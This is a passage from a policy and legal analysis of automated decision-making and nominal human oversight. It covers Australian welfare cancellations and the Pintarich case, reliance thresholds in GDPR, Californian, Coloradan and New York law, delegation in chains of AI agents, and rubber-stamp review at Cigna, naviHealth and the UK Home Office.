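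The officers' part is less clear. Information Age quotes the Ombudsman's finding that the decision-makers did not exercise the discretion either. An officer who knew about the change might have raised the problem or held back the entry that triggered the cancellation. But the system treated the record of a missed appointment as the decision to cancel, so an officer could record the missed appointment carefully and never get to decide whether to cancel.

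For most job seekers, contractors providing employment services set the compulsory tasks. At some stages, the contractor also decided whether a person had a valid reason for missing a task, while at others a public servant decided. An officer considering a cancellation therefore faced a history of failures that partly reflected the contractor's judgement.

The Ombudsman concluded that the cancellations were contrary to law. He recommended annual training on discretion for staff who make these decisions, and told the department not to resume cancellations until its policies, processes and systems complied. The department accepted all of his recommendations (DEWR, *Secretary's statement in response to the Ombudsman's report*, 2025). Training alone would have changed little, because a trained officer would still need a way to record "no excuse, but do not cancel".

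### Powers entrusted to a named official

The Australian cancellations were unlawful because administrative law restricts how public bodies may use powers given by statute. Statutes usually give a power to the holder of an office, such as a minister or a tax commissioner. In common-law countries, that person must exercise it personally unless the statute allows them to delegate it or implies that their staff may act in their name. Large departments depend on these exceptions. In Australia, for example, so many people ask the Commissioner of Taxation to cancel interest on tax debts that the Commissioner has delegated this power to deputies, who authorise other officers to use it in their name.

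An officer who receives the power in this way must actually exercise it. They may take advice, including from software, but they may not simply adopt someone else's conclusion. Under the rule against fettering discretion, an official who has a choice under the statute also may not give it up in advance. They can follow a policy to help them treat similar cases alike, but they must stay willing to consider exceptions. For example, a policy of normally refusing late applications still allows an exception for someone who was in hospital at the deadline. An online form that closes at midnight and that staff cannot reopen rules out that exception.

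The rule applies only where the law gives the official a choice. Before 2022, the Australian statute said that the official "must" act, so automatic cancellation roughly matched its wording. Once Parliament introduced a discretion, the same step fettered it. Any program that applies a fixed rule is therefore vulnerable to a change in the law, and people outside the agency may not notice the problem because the agency's letters look the same as before.

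These limits generally do not apply to private deployers. A bank may tell its staff never to depart from a score, and a customer who is refused must then rely on data protection, consumer or discrimination law.

### What *Pintarich* implies for automated letters

A harder question is whether an agency has made a decision when its automated letter expresses a view that no official formed. The Federal Court of Australia considered this on appeal in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest, and had asked it to cancel the interest. The officer handling his request, Mr Celantano, typed some information into a template, and the system generated a letter stating that the office would accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 and that this sum included interest.

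Mr Celantano did not read the letter before it went out. According to Accountants Daily, he could not change the letter's text or the interest figure in the system. He had meant only to give Mr Pintarich time to pay the tax itself while the office considered the interest. He also believed he needed a senior colleague's approval to cancel more than A$75,000 of interest, although he had the legal authority to cancel all of it. Mr Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed the money from his bank and paid on time. In 2016 the tax office decided to cancel only part of the interest and demanded the rest.

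All three judges read the letter as an offer to settle the whole debt, but two held that the tax office had made no decision about the interest. In their view, a decision generally requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. Mr Celantano had sent a letter but had reached no conclusion on the interest, so the office was free to decide it in 2016. They accepted that this might seem unfair, but called the circumstances "quite unusual".

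Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practices and whether the outside world would understand the letter as a decision. He thought an authorised officer who sends such a letter cannot disown it by saying he meant something else. He doubted that the situation would be rare, since departments already used automated systems for bulk decisions. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, supports him by citing a journalist's 2017 count of 29 legislative provisions that allowed computers to make decisions for 11 federal agencies. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal because it saw too little prospect of success.

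Under the ruling, someone who receives a favourable letter can probably hold the agency to it if an officer read and approved it, but the agency may be free to change its mind if the officer sent it unread. An agency could therefore benefit from a lack of review, although it would lose public trust and would usually need evidence that the letter did not reflect anyone's conclusion. After the case, the tax office promised to make its automated letters reliable, as Huggins reports.

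An unfavourable notice raises a different problem. Suppose a system sends a letter cancelling a benefit when the statute requires an official to consider the case and nobody has. On the majority's reasoning, the recipient could argue that no one validly cancelled the benefit. But the agency could reply that a court has nothing to review, because Australia's main judicial review statute is concerned with "decisions". *Deliberation and automation*, a peer-reviewed article on the judgment, argues for a flexible, modern reading of that word.

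After *Pintarich*, a court can still reject the agency's reply. The majority said that its description of a decision might not suit every issue, and found little help in earlier cases on what courts can review. Some statutes also treat a computer's output as the agency's decision, so the lack of a mental process should not matter there. People in Mr Pintarich's position may have another remedy. He tried to argue on appeal that the letter was a binding contract, or that the office could not go back on a statement he had relied on. The court refused to consider these arguments because he raised them too late, but a future taxpayer could make them at the start of a case.

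### Programs that check other programs

An agency embarrassed by unread letters might have a second program read them. This is cheap, and fatigue doesn't affect the program. The second program helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

Suppose the first program decides 100,000 cases and gets 5% of them wrong, which makes 5,000 errors. If the checker misses 10% of these, 500 wrong decisions go out, or 0.5% of all cases. That figure assumes the checker is no worse at the cases the first program gets wrong than at other cases. If the two share a flaw, the checker might miss 80% of the errors, and 4,000 wrong decisions would go out, or 4% of all cases.

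With such a flaw, agreement between the programs is weak evidence that a decision is correct. Even if the checker never objects to a correct decision, it passes 99,000 of the 100,000 cases, and about 4% of those are wrong, compared with 5% without a checker. A manager who sees that the two systems agreed on 99% of cases may well conclude that errors are rare.

Two programs can share a flaw because they come from the same supplier, learned from the same past decisions or apply the same misreading of the law. They may also use the same faulty record. If a database lists a claimant's annual pay as her monthly pay, both programs will calculate that she earns too much for a benefit. A caseworker could call her, or notice from her rent that the figure cannot be right.

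In the Australian welfare case, general quality assurance at DEWR and Services Australia, the agency that delivers the payments, did not reveal that the system ignored the new discretion. A checking program built from the old rules would have approved all 964 cancellations, since each followed those rules. Someone had to compare the rules with the current statute to find the error.

A supplier's claim that its checker catches 90% of errors is therefore not enough, because the deployer needs to know how many of the first program's own errors it catches, including those that come from bad data or outdated rules. Even a checker that performs well on this test is not a human reviewer. The GDPR does not specify who must hear a person's challenge to an automated decision, but Levitina argues that the final arbiter cannot logically be another layer of automation. A checker can still help choose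 which cases a person looks at first. But if the person looks only at cases where the two programs disagree, no one will see the errors that both programs make.

### Authority in chains of AI agents

AI agents make delegation between programs more common. An agent is software that carries out a task in several steps, choosing which tools to use, and it can pass parts of the task to other agents. A council's agent for housing applications might use a second agent to collect an applicant's documents and a third to assess her income. If the council then wrongly refuses her application, it may struggle to establish who authorised each step.

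Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, define an agent's authority as the data it may access, the inferences it may draw, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. They distinguish ordinary access control, which covers only the data, from "action control", which covers the other three when the agent acts. They also propose an auditable record from the source data to the effect of an action, with an entry for every handover between agents.

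Defining authority as sets allows a strict rule for handovers, under which an agent may pass on only a subset of the authority it holds. If the housing agent may read income records but not medical records, it cannot give another agent access to medical records for this task. The system must apply this limit to the whole chain. Otherwise, an agent allowed only to collect documents could ask a more powerful agent to refuse the application, and the refusal would go through because the second agent normally has that power.

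Three further safeguards tie the chain of delegation to a person. Every task should carry the name of the official or employee on whose authority it began, so that "the system" never appears as the decision-maker. That authority should expire, for instance when the batch of applications is finished or the rules change. Each entry in the record should show who passed on which permissions, to which agent, and until when. If the authority for Australia's automatic cancellations had expired when the statute changed, someone would have had to authorise them again in 2022 and might have noticed the new discretion.

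These measures limit what agents can do and help investigators trace decisions, but they do not ensure sound judgement. An agent can stay within its permissions and still refuse the wrong applicant, and a named official may have approved 5,000 tasks at once without looking at any of them. In a public body, that official must also have had the legal power to delegate the decision, which technical permissions cannot grant.

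UK regulators addressed AI agents in March 2026, according to a law firm's briefing (Gray and Lethaby, 2026). Under guidance from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, a business is as responsible for what its AI agent does as for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The CMA expects a person to check the agent's decisions proactively and the business to correct problems quickly. Under the ICO's draft guidance on automated decisions, the usual test of meaningful human involvement applies to agents, and the organisation using an agent is responsible for compliance even when the system belongs to a third party.

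The comparison with employees shows who must answer to the customer, but not how much checking is enough. The CMA recommends "regular" human oversight, which a business could reasonably read as checking a weekly sample of an agent's decisions. This would catch many repeated mistakes, but the ICO's rejection of spot checks would still apply, so the business would have to offer human review on request to customers whose cases nobody had checked.

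### When delegation preserves oversight

Much of this delegation is unavoidable, and some of it improves decisions. A tax commissioner cannot personally consider every request to cancel interest. Huggins, who criticises the outcome in *Pintarich*, accepts that automation can make decisions more efficient and consistent, especially when there are many to make. Contractors can supply expertise that an agency lacks. A clinician who works with nerve stimulators can judge a request for one better than a general administrator can. Such experts could help reduce spending on low-value services, on which Medicare spent $5.8 billion in 2022, according to an estimate cited by National Law Review.

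Delegation to a contractor preserves oversight if the reviewer has enough time and the reviewer's employer has no financial interest in the answer. CMS could pay the same fee for accurate approvals and accurate refusals, and more for complex files. The pilot is meant to find waste, and equal fees would give the companies less reason to look for it, so CMS would have to audit approvals as closely as refusals. Such audits seem a better way to deal with lax reviewers than paying only for refusals.

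Junior staff need written authority that states what they may decide, and software that lets them do it. Mr Celantano had more power than he realised, and Australia's welfare officers had discretion that their system did not account for. Before introducing a system, an agency can test for both problems by giving a few officers a case that deserves an exception and checking whether they know they may grant one and whether the software accepts it. Officers also need a way to send a case that exceeds their authority to someone who can decide it, before the system issues a letter.

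Automation is easiest to justify when it can only help the person concerned. Cohere Health says its software approves clear requests and passes all the others to a clinician. Mistakes in such a process cost the insurer money but do not by themselves deny anyone treatment. Clinicians also have more time for the remaining files. This benefit disappears if the company then employs fewer clinicians, so the contract should specify a minimum amount of clinician time for each request that the software does not approve.

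## Scores that are called advice but settle the outcome

A bank can bypass human oversight without an outside scoring company or contractor. It can build its own credit score, show it to loan officers as a recommendation, and have an officer sign each refusal. If the officers nearly always follow the score, it becomes a proxy for their decision. Whether the law still treats the score as advice depends on how heavily the officers rely on it. Legislators have worded this reliance threshold in several ways, and the same bank can fall below one version and well above another.

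### How a recommendation becomes the outcome

A fixed cut-off is the most visible way to make a score settle the outcome. A lender may tell its officers to refuse anyone who scores below 600 unless the circumstances are exceptional. If the policy doesn't define "exceptional", officers will rarely risk an exception, so they will refuse almost everyone below 600. A manager chose the cut-off, but without knowing anything about the people it would exclude.

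A default outcome takes effect unless someone stops it. In 2018 a lawyer for Amazon said in a letter to the US National Labor Relations Board that the company's warehouse software "automatically generates any warnings or terminations" over productivity without input from supervisors. When The Verge published the letter, Amazon replied that supervisors could override the process (SmarterArticles, 2026, *No Robo Bosses Act*). Both statements can be true, because if supervisors can override the software but never do, every dismissal goes ahead without their input.

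Some organisations require approval only when an officer departs from the recommendation. Suppose an officer can accept a score in one minute, but needs twenty to write a justification and persuade a manager to allow an exception. An officer with a daily target will then avoid disagreeing with the score, even though no rule forbids it.

Fraud flags can combine these methods. A flag is supposed to prompt an investigation. If caseworkers cannot pay a flagged claim until an investigator clears it, and investigators have time for only half of these claims, the flag is in effect a refusal for the other half.

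The researcher Ben Wagner named this pattern "quasi-automation" in 2019. According to SmarterArticles, he meant an otherwise automated process that includes people only as rubber stamps, and he warned that rules for purely automated decisions do not apply to it. How far this is true depends on how the rule is worded.

### How legislators have worded the threshold

The hardest legal threshold to reach is that a decision was based "solely" on automation. Article 22 of the GDPR uses the word, and so does California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, Californian employers may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee.

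SB 947 adds a lower threshold, under which an employer that "primarily" relies on the system's output must direct a person to corroborate the decision, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026). If that person cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on software and that a human corroborated the output.

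Under the statute, the reviewer may consult supervisors' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews or witnesses, but may also rely on the data that produced the output. Suppose warehouse software counts 50 idle minutes in a shift and recommends dismissal. A reviewer can open the scanner log, find the same 50 minutes and corroborate the result. A conversation with the worker might have revealed that the scanner was broken, but the statute does not require one.

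The statute does not define "primarily relies", and litigation will likely test what it means, according to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*. SB 7, the broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025, had the same problem. It gave no clear guidance on where primary reliance ends and sole reliance begins, as Fisher Phillips' *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace* noted.

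California did reduce what employers gain from this vagueness. Once someone shows that an employer used a system to make a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. "Deactivation" looks like a leftover from earlier versions of the bill, which covered deactivations as well as dismissals, according to the summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). An employer could therefore argue that the burden of proof does not shift when it dismisses someone, although the same sentence in the bill later mentions termination.

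The penalty is $500 per violation, and only the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law. If each dismissal counted as one violation, an employer that broke the rule in 300 dismissals would owe $150,000.

Under the "substantial factor" test in Colorado's 2024 AI act, an AI system only had to assist in a decision and be capable of altering it, according to Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*. Colorado repealed the act in May 2026, before it took effect. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies when an output "materially influences" a decision, meaning that it is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending.

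National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes the new standard as higher than the old one because it requires that the output actually affected the result, not just that it could have. The difference may be small in practice because the statute lists scoring and recommending as ways of affecting an outcome.

The new law should take effect on 1 January 2027, but a lawsuit could delay it. xAI challenged the 2024 act in federal court. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the court then ordered the attorney general not to pursue violations that occur before it rules on xAI's request for an injunction or within 14 days after that ruling, and the order also covers violations of a replacement law. The case was still pending in October, as Mondaq's *Colorado’s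 Proposed ADMT Rules* (2026) reports.

The attorney general's rules were also still in draft when the state held its hearing on 26 October. The August draft had offered two standards for material influence, and a revised draft of 6 October adopted the second. Byte Back (2026) had judged that the second standard would make it easier for businesses to place their tools outside the law. The attorney general said that early enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations", according to the US Chamber of Commerce's submission (Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). A bypass that developed gradually as workloads grew would fall outside that focus because it would not be intentional.

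New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that employers use "to substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions on hiring and promotion. The city's rules narrow this to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. Employers must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates, but the law does not require human review.

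California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making use similar words with a different meaning. They apply to technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Substantial replacement means deciding without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it alongside other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An earlier draft also covered outputs that served as a "key factor" in a human's decision, but the state's privacy agency dropped that provision. Businesses that already use the covered technology for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027.

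### One lender under each wording

A hypothetical lender uses software that scores every application and recommends refusing the weakest. Its officers refuse 98 of every 100 applications with that recommendation and approve the other two. An officer signs every refusal. The screen links to the applicant's pay slips and bank statements, but officers seldom open them.

In the EU, Article 22 applies to lending decisions that are solely automated. The lender will point to the two approvals as proof that its officers have real authority. Those approvals are good evidence that officers were involved in those two cases. But if an officer signed any of the other 98 decisions without considering the application, the signature was only a token step and the refusal still counts as solely automated. The CJEU's SCHUFA ruling might lead to the same result by treating the score as the decision, but the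 Court was closing a gap between two companies, and this lender already holds all the information.

The lender could legitimately take its decisions outside Article 22 by having officers read the pay slips and weigh them against the score. It could also, with much less work, have them add a standard sentence claiming that they did.

The word "primarily" in SB 947 does not protect loan applicants, because the law covers only the discipline and dismissal of employees. It would protect one of the lender's own officers in California if the lender dismissed her mainly because software rated her as too slow. If it applied to loans, the word would very probably cover the 98 refusals, since the officers consult almost nothing but the score. The lender could respond by listing income, debts and length of employment as separate criteria and claiming that none is primary, even if the score already includes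 all of them. It might not need to do this, because an officer could corroborate each score by checking it against the data used to produce it.

Colorado's old "substantial factor" test would easily have covered this lender, regardless of the signatures and the two approvals. The score would have been capable of altering the decision even if officers had followed it in only 60 cases out of 100. Almost the only way for the lender to avoid the test would have been to keep the score from the officers.

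The new Colorado law covers lending too. Crenshaw reports that, under the October draft, the state presumes an output materially influenced the decision if it concerns the applicant, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it is "consistent with the outcome". If the officers saw the score, all 98 refusals meet these conditions. The lender can rebut the presumption by showing, among other things, that an officer independently reviewed substantial information.

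If it cannot, it must explain the score's role to each refused applicant within 30 days and offer a human review on request, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The Colorado General Assembly requires the reviewer to be trained, have authority to override the decision, consider the available primary evidence and not default to the system's output. A notice that federal credit law already requires can replace the Colorado notice if it contains the same information.

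The lender might also try to avoid Colorado's law by relabelling a low score as a "fraud risk", since the law does not cover fraud-prevention technology. But the score predicts missed payments, not fraud, so a regulator who examined its purpose should reject the label.

Local Law 144 does not apply to loans. If it did, it would cover the lender as long as the score counted for more than any other factor. The lender could change its policy to give the score and the applicant's income equal weight, and argue that it no longer met the definition. Equal weight would not help in Colorado. The August draft, Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), gave the example of an employer weighting a score equally with its interviewers' scores as a use that the notice must describe.

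California's privacy regulations list lending among the decisions they cover, but the state's privacy act exempts personal data already governed by federal financial privacy law, which removes most consumer loan files. In the remaining cases, or at another business that worked the same way, a signature without analysis would not count as human involvement. To fall outside the rules, the business would have to train its officers, let them change the result and have them analyse other relevant information. A business that actually did all this would give applicants most of the protection that human oversight requirements are meant to provide.

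### What happened when employers judged their own tools

Local Law 144 provides evidence of what organisations do when they decide for themselves whether they meet a reliance threshold. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3%).

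The study cannot show how many of the others broke the law. An employer that uses no such software has nothing to publish, and neither does one that has decided its software does not "substantially assist" its recruiters. In both cases an outsider finds no published audit, which the researchers call "null compliance". Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. This ratio compares how often a tool selects members of one group with how often it selects members of the most favoured group, and a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign in US discrimination law. Employers with worse results may have concluded that the law did not apply to them, or the tools in use may have performed well.

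The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) examined the city department responsible for the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about hiring software did not reach the right place. The auditors also found at least 17 potential cases of non-compliance among 32 companies where the department's own check had found one.

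The word "potential" matters because the auditors could not determine from public material how much weight each employer gave its software. Still, a complaint system was unlikely to work here, because candidates learn about the software mainly from the notice, and an employer that thinks the law does not apply to it does not send one.

Where a statute places the threshold matters as well as how it is worded. New York put it in the definition of the tool, so an employer that considers itself below the threshold has no duties. SB 947 defines an automated decision system more broadly, as one that helps with or replaces human decisions and materially affects people, and uses "solely" and "primarily" only to determine what the employer must do. An employer that uses such a system for discipline is therefore covered by the law and may have to prove how much it relied on the output.

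### Whether a decisive recommendation should count as a decision

One reason to treat a decisive recommendation as a decision is that an applicant refused because of a score loses the loan whether the lender calls the score advice or a verdict. If the label mattered, an organisation could avoid the rule by editing its manual. The organisation also holds nearly all the evidence of how its officers use the score. A rule that ignores the label and makes the organisation produce this evidence removes the incentive for token review. Even Colorado's draft rules may leave too much room for avoidance. EPIC, a US privacy group, told the October hearing that many of them would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility.

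Businesses object that such a rule covers ordinary decision aids. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reports that Newsom vetoed SB 7 partly because it imposed notices on companies using "even the most innocuous tools". CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, complains that Colorado's threshold is significantly lower than California's "replace or substantially replace". Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* says that a recruiter who looks at a ranked list and hires from the top would trigger the Colorado presumption.

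The ranked list is a weak example of overreach. If a recruiter with 500 applicants interviews only the top ten and never considers the other 490, the ranking has settled their cases. The objection is stronger for tools that nobody would expect to decide anything, but legislators can exclude those by name. Colorado's law excludes calculators, databases and spell-checkers, along with tools used solely to summarise or organise information for human review. That last exclusion is risky, because a summary that omits an applicant's explanation for a missed payment can settle a case without producing a score.

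Crenshaw objects more convincingly that Colorado's presumption confuses correlation with causation. A trained officer who independently reaches the same conclusion as the software still triggers the presumption, which puts accurate tools and careful officers at a disadvantage.

Suppose that the lender's officers, working without the score, would have refused 90 of the same 100 applicants. The score then caused at least eight of the 98 refusals, but the presumption covers all 98. It would be wrong about the score's effect on most of these applicants. That error does little harm, however, because the presumption leads only to an explanation and a possible review. The lender can also rebut it, and only the lender can readily find out what its officers would have done without the score. A presumption this broad would be harder to defend if it triggered a prohibition like Article 22.

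The grounds for rebuttal also need careful limits. Crenshaw writes that the October draft accepts "consistently applied hard cut-offs" as grounds for rebuttal. This makes sense for a cut-off on a separate fact, such as whether the applicant has a nursing licence, because if the applicant fails it, the score made no difference. But if the provision also covered cut-offs on the score itself, the lender could escape the rule by removing its officers' discretion, which would make the score more decisive. The Chamber wants the state to go further and exclude tools that apply criteria people have set in advance. That would be reasonable for a simple income limit, but not for a machine-learning score with a human-chosen cut-off.

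The remaining complaint is that businesses cannot tell in advance how courts will interpret "primarily" or "materially". A numerical rule would be clearer, but agreement rates are too easy to adjust to serve as the legal test. If the law treated a recommendation as the decision whenever staff followed it in at least 95% of cases, the lender could approve four more borderline applicants in every hundred, lower its rate to 94% and go on refusing the rest unread. The rule would also catch a lender whose officers worked carefully but usually agreed with an unusually accurate score. Agreement rates are still useful for choosing which organisations to investigate.

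### Graded duties

Legislators can also attach different duties to different degrees of human involvement, so that an organisation gains less by staying just below a single threshold. The rules under Colorado's older Privacy Act already do this for profiling that leads to granting or refusing services such as loans, housing or insurance. In solely automated processing, no human takes part. In "human reviewed" processing, someone looks at the result without considering it in any depth. In "human involved" processing, someone meaningfully considers the data or the output and has the authority to change the outcome.

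Davis Wright Tremaine explains that a consumer can opt out of the first two grades, but a company may refuse the request if a human was involved and the company gives the consumer certain information about the decision. Adding a reviewer therefore helps the company only if the reviewer considers the case instead of just signing off on the automated result. If these rules covered our lender, it would have to honour opt-outs from applicants whose files its officers never open.

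The weakness of this arrangement, as with any threshold that organisations apply to themselves, is that the company decides whether its reviewers were "involved" or merely "reviewed" and has a reason to choose the more favourable grade. More grades also mean more boundaries to dispute. Colorado now has two overlapping schemes, and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the 2026 law does not explain how they fit together.

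A better version would tie the lightest duties to facts that an outsider can check, such as whether a score appeared on the officer's screen. How much weight the officer gave the score is much harder to establish. The division used for credit agencies' scores would work here too. The applicant would get an explanation whenever an officer had seen a score, and a right to human review only when the score was decisive. The organisation would have to prove that a score was not decisive. The strictest rules, such as a prohibition or a right to opt out, would apply where nobody had considered the case. A lender that wrongly placed itself in a milder category would still have to send the explanation, so the applicant would at least know that there was something to challenge.

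The main drawback is the large number of notices, many about scores that made no difference. Sending them only after an unfavourable decision would reduce that number. California's experience suggests this can also make a law easier to pass. Newsom vetoed SB 7, which would have required employers to tell workers in advance which systems they used, but signed SB 947, which requires a notice only after an employer has disciplined or dismissed someone.

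## Signatures, clicks and review times that stand in for judgement

An organisation that must prove its reviewers considered a case cannot show what they were thinking, so it records proxies such as signatures, clicks and review times. This allows nominal review, in which a reviewer completes every recorded step without assessing the case.

Organisations need such records, since a court can hardly examine a review that left no trace. But the records cause problems when managers also use them to manage staff. A manager can see how many files each officer closed today, but not how many wrong recommendations each officer caught, because nobody knows in advance which ones were wrong. An officer who spends half an hour on a difficult file and corrects it therefore looks less productive than a colleague who confirms everything and has a full set of signatures. After a few appraisals, both will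 understand that their employer rewards closing files quickly, even if the written procedure still requires them to consider each case on its merits.

The signature also affects who gets the blame. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that oversight rules let agencies and software vendors shift responsibility for a system's errors onto the junior staff who operate it. An officer who signed 400 decisions in a day is formally answerable for all of them, even though her employer set the number.

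### What a workload allows

A reviewer with 400 files in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, including the time to open the file and record the result. At ten minutes a file, she could review 48. Reviewing all 400 in a day at that pace would take more than eight reviewers working without a break.

She could divide her time unevenly. If she spends ten minutes on each of 20 files, the other 380 get about 44 seconds each. This is sensible if she can tell which 20 need attention. But if she can only go by the system's own confidence, its high-confidence errors will be among the 380.

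Employers have a financial reason to accept a signature or click in place of judgement. Suppose the system is wrong in one case out of 100 and a reviewer spends ten minutes on each file. Even if she catches every error, she works nearly 17 hours for each one she finds. The employer pays for those hours, but the error mostly harms the person wrongly refused.

Review times are better evidence that a review did not happen than that it did. Nobody can read a medical file in two seconds, so a log full of two-second reviews is strong evidence that nobody read the files. A log of ten-minute reviews may only mean that the officer left files open while answering email. Software that locks the "confirm" button for three minutes would limit each officer to 160 files in an eight-hour day, which might force the employer to hire more people, but officers could still wait out the three minutes without reading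 the file.

### Cigna's bulk denials

*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, a 2023 ProPublica investigation by Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, describes how a large American health insurer reviewed claims. Cigna used a system called PxDx to check whether the test or procedure on a claim was one it accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If not, the claim went to a company doctor, because many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. The doctors could sign the refusals in batches. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor told the reporters. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

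At that rate, the doctors spent about 100 hours on 300,000 claims. The average could hide only a few careful reviews. Even if they had spent all 100 hours on ten-minute reviews, they could have reviewed only 600 claims, or one in 500.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine procedures and doesn't deny anyone care, because the check happens after treatment. But the patient may still get the bill. A better defence would be that comparing a diagnosis with a list is a clerical task to which a doctor adds nothing. That may be true, but a doctor who opened the patient's record might find a good reason for the test that the diagnosis code does not capture. If Cigna thought this too rare to be worth checking, it was arguing for automated refusals rather than for refusals signed by a doctor.

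Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed. At that stage a judge decides only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim, so the ruling did not establish how the doctors worked.

### Targets built around nH Predict

Cigna's doctors had little time, while staff at naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, were reportedly under pressure to meet a performance target. naviHealth's program nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. The company used it for people in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare. Ross and Herman reported in STAT in November 2023 (*UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care*) that managers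 had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the program's estimate, and then tightened the target to 1%.

On an estimated stay of 20 days, 3% is about 14 hours and 1% is less than five hours. An employee who thinks a patient needs three more days cannot meet the target for that patient. If managers measure the average across her caseload, she can allow the three days only by ending other patients' care earlier than estimated. Staff were still formally allowed to disagree with the estimate, but doing so counted against them.

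A target like this also ruins the evidence an outsider might use to judge the program. If staff are paid to make stays end close to the estimate, a match between estimated and actual stays does not show whether the estimates were right.

The families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in the same month. Their complaint alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed refusals, and that more than 90% of the appealed refusals were reversed. At those rates, 100,000 refusals would lead to about 200 appeals, of which at least 180 would succeed. The people who appeal probably have stronger cases than the rest, so we can't infer that 90% of all refusals were wrong. But 180 mistakes among 200 appeals is a poor result for a process that supposedly included a human check, and the other 99,800 refusals would never be examined on appeal.

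UnitedHealth says that nH Predict is a guide for planning patients' care and that it does not use the program to decide coverage. In February 2025 the court dismissed five of the seven claims. The remaining two, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, are based on the insurer's own documents, in which it told members that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. A promise of human review can therefore give customers a contractual claim even where no statute gives them a right to that review. As in the Cigna case, the court did not decide whether the allegations were true.

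### Explaining only disagreement

The reported pressure is much milder in the UK Home Office, which runs the immigration system. Its IPIC tool (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases) recommends which cases officials should take up and what action to consider. The campaign group Privacy International obtained documents about it through freedom of information requests. *AI tool could influence Home Office immigration decisions, critics say* (Booth, 2024) reports that officials must explain in writing why they reject a recommendation, but need not explain why they accept one. The Home Office described IPIC as a rules-based tool for managing work and said that officials review every recommendation.

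Requiring officials to explain why they disagree with a tool helps a department notice when the tool is wrong, and discourages officials from departing from it on a whim. But it also makes disagreeing more work than agreeing, as it does for loan officers who must justify every exception.

An experiment suggests that people accept more errors when rejecting them takes even a little extra work. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people check AI suggestions in an image-labelling task. Some had to correct any error they reported, while the others only had to report it. Those who had to make corrections were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Paying participants for good performance had no consistent effect. Labelling images differs greatly from deciding whether to remove someone from the country. An official may try harder when more is at stake, but she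 may also be more tired and more worried about how her manager will judge her explanation.

People outside the Home Office can't easily find out how often officials reject IPIC's recommendations. Schwarzmann, a lawyer who represents migrants, writes in *The Computer Says So* (2024) that the department does not routinely tell the people affected when it uses such immigration tools. None of her clients had ever received a notice about one, although Home Office policies increasingly mention them. A migrant who doesn't know that a recommendation existed can't ask whether the official considered anything else.

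### Fabricated involvement

The Working Party's guidelines on Article 22 of the GDPR state that a controller cannot avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement". They give an example, which the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) quotes in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*: if someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without any actual influence on the result, the decisions are still solely automated.

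In the example, "fabricating" human involvement does not require deceit. The employee who routinely applies the profiles may be sincere, and so may her employer. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK's ICO, reports that most employers in the regulator's recruitment study, for example, thought their staff were meaningfully involved.

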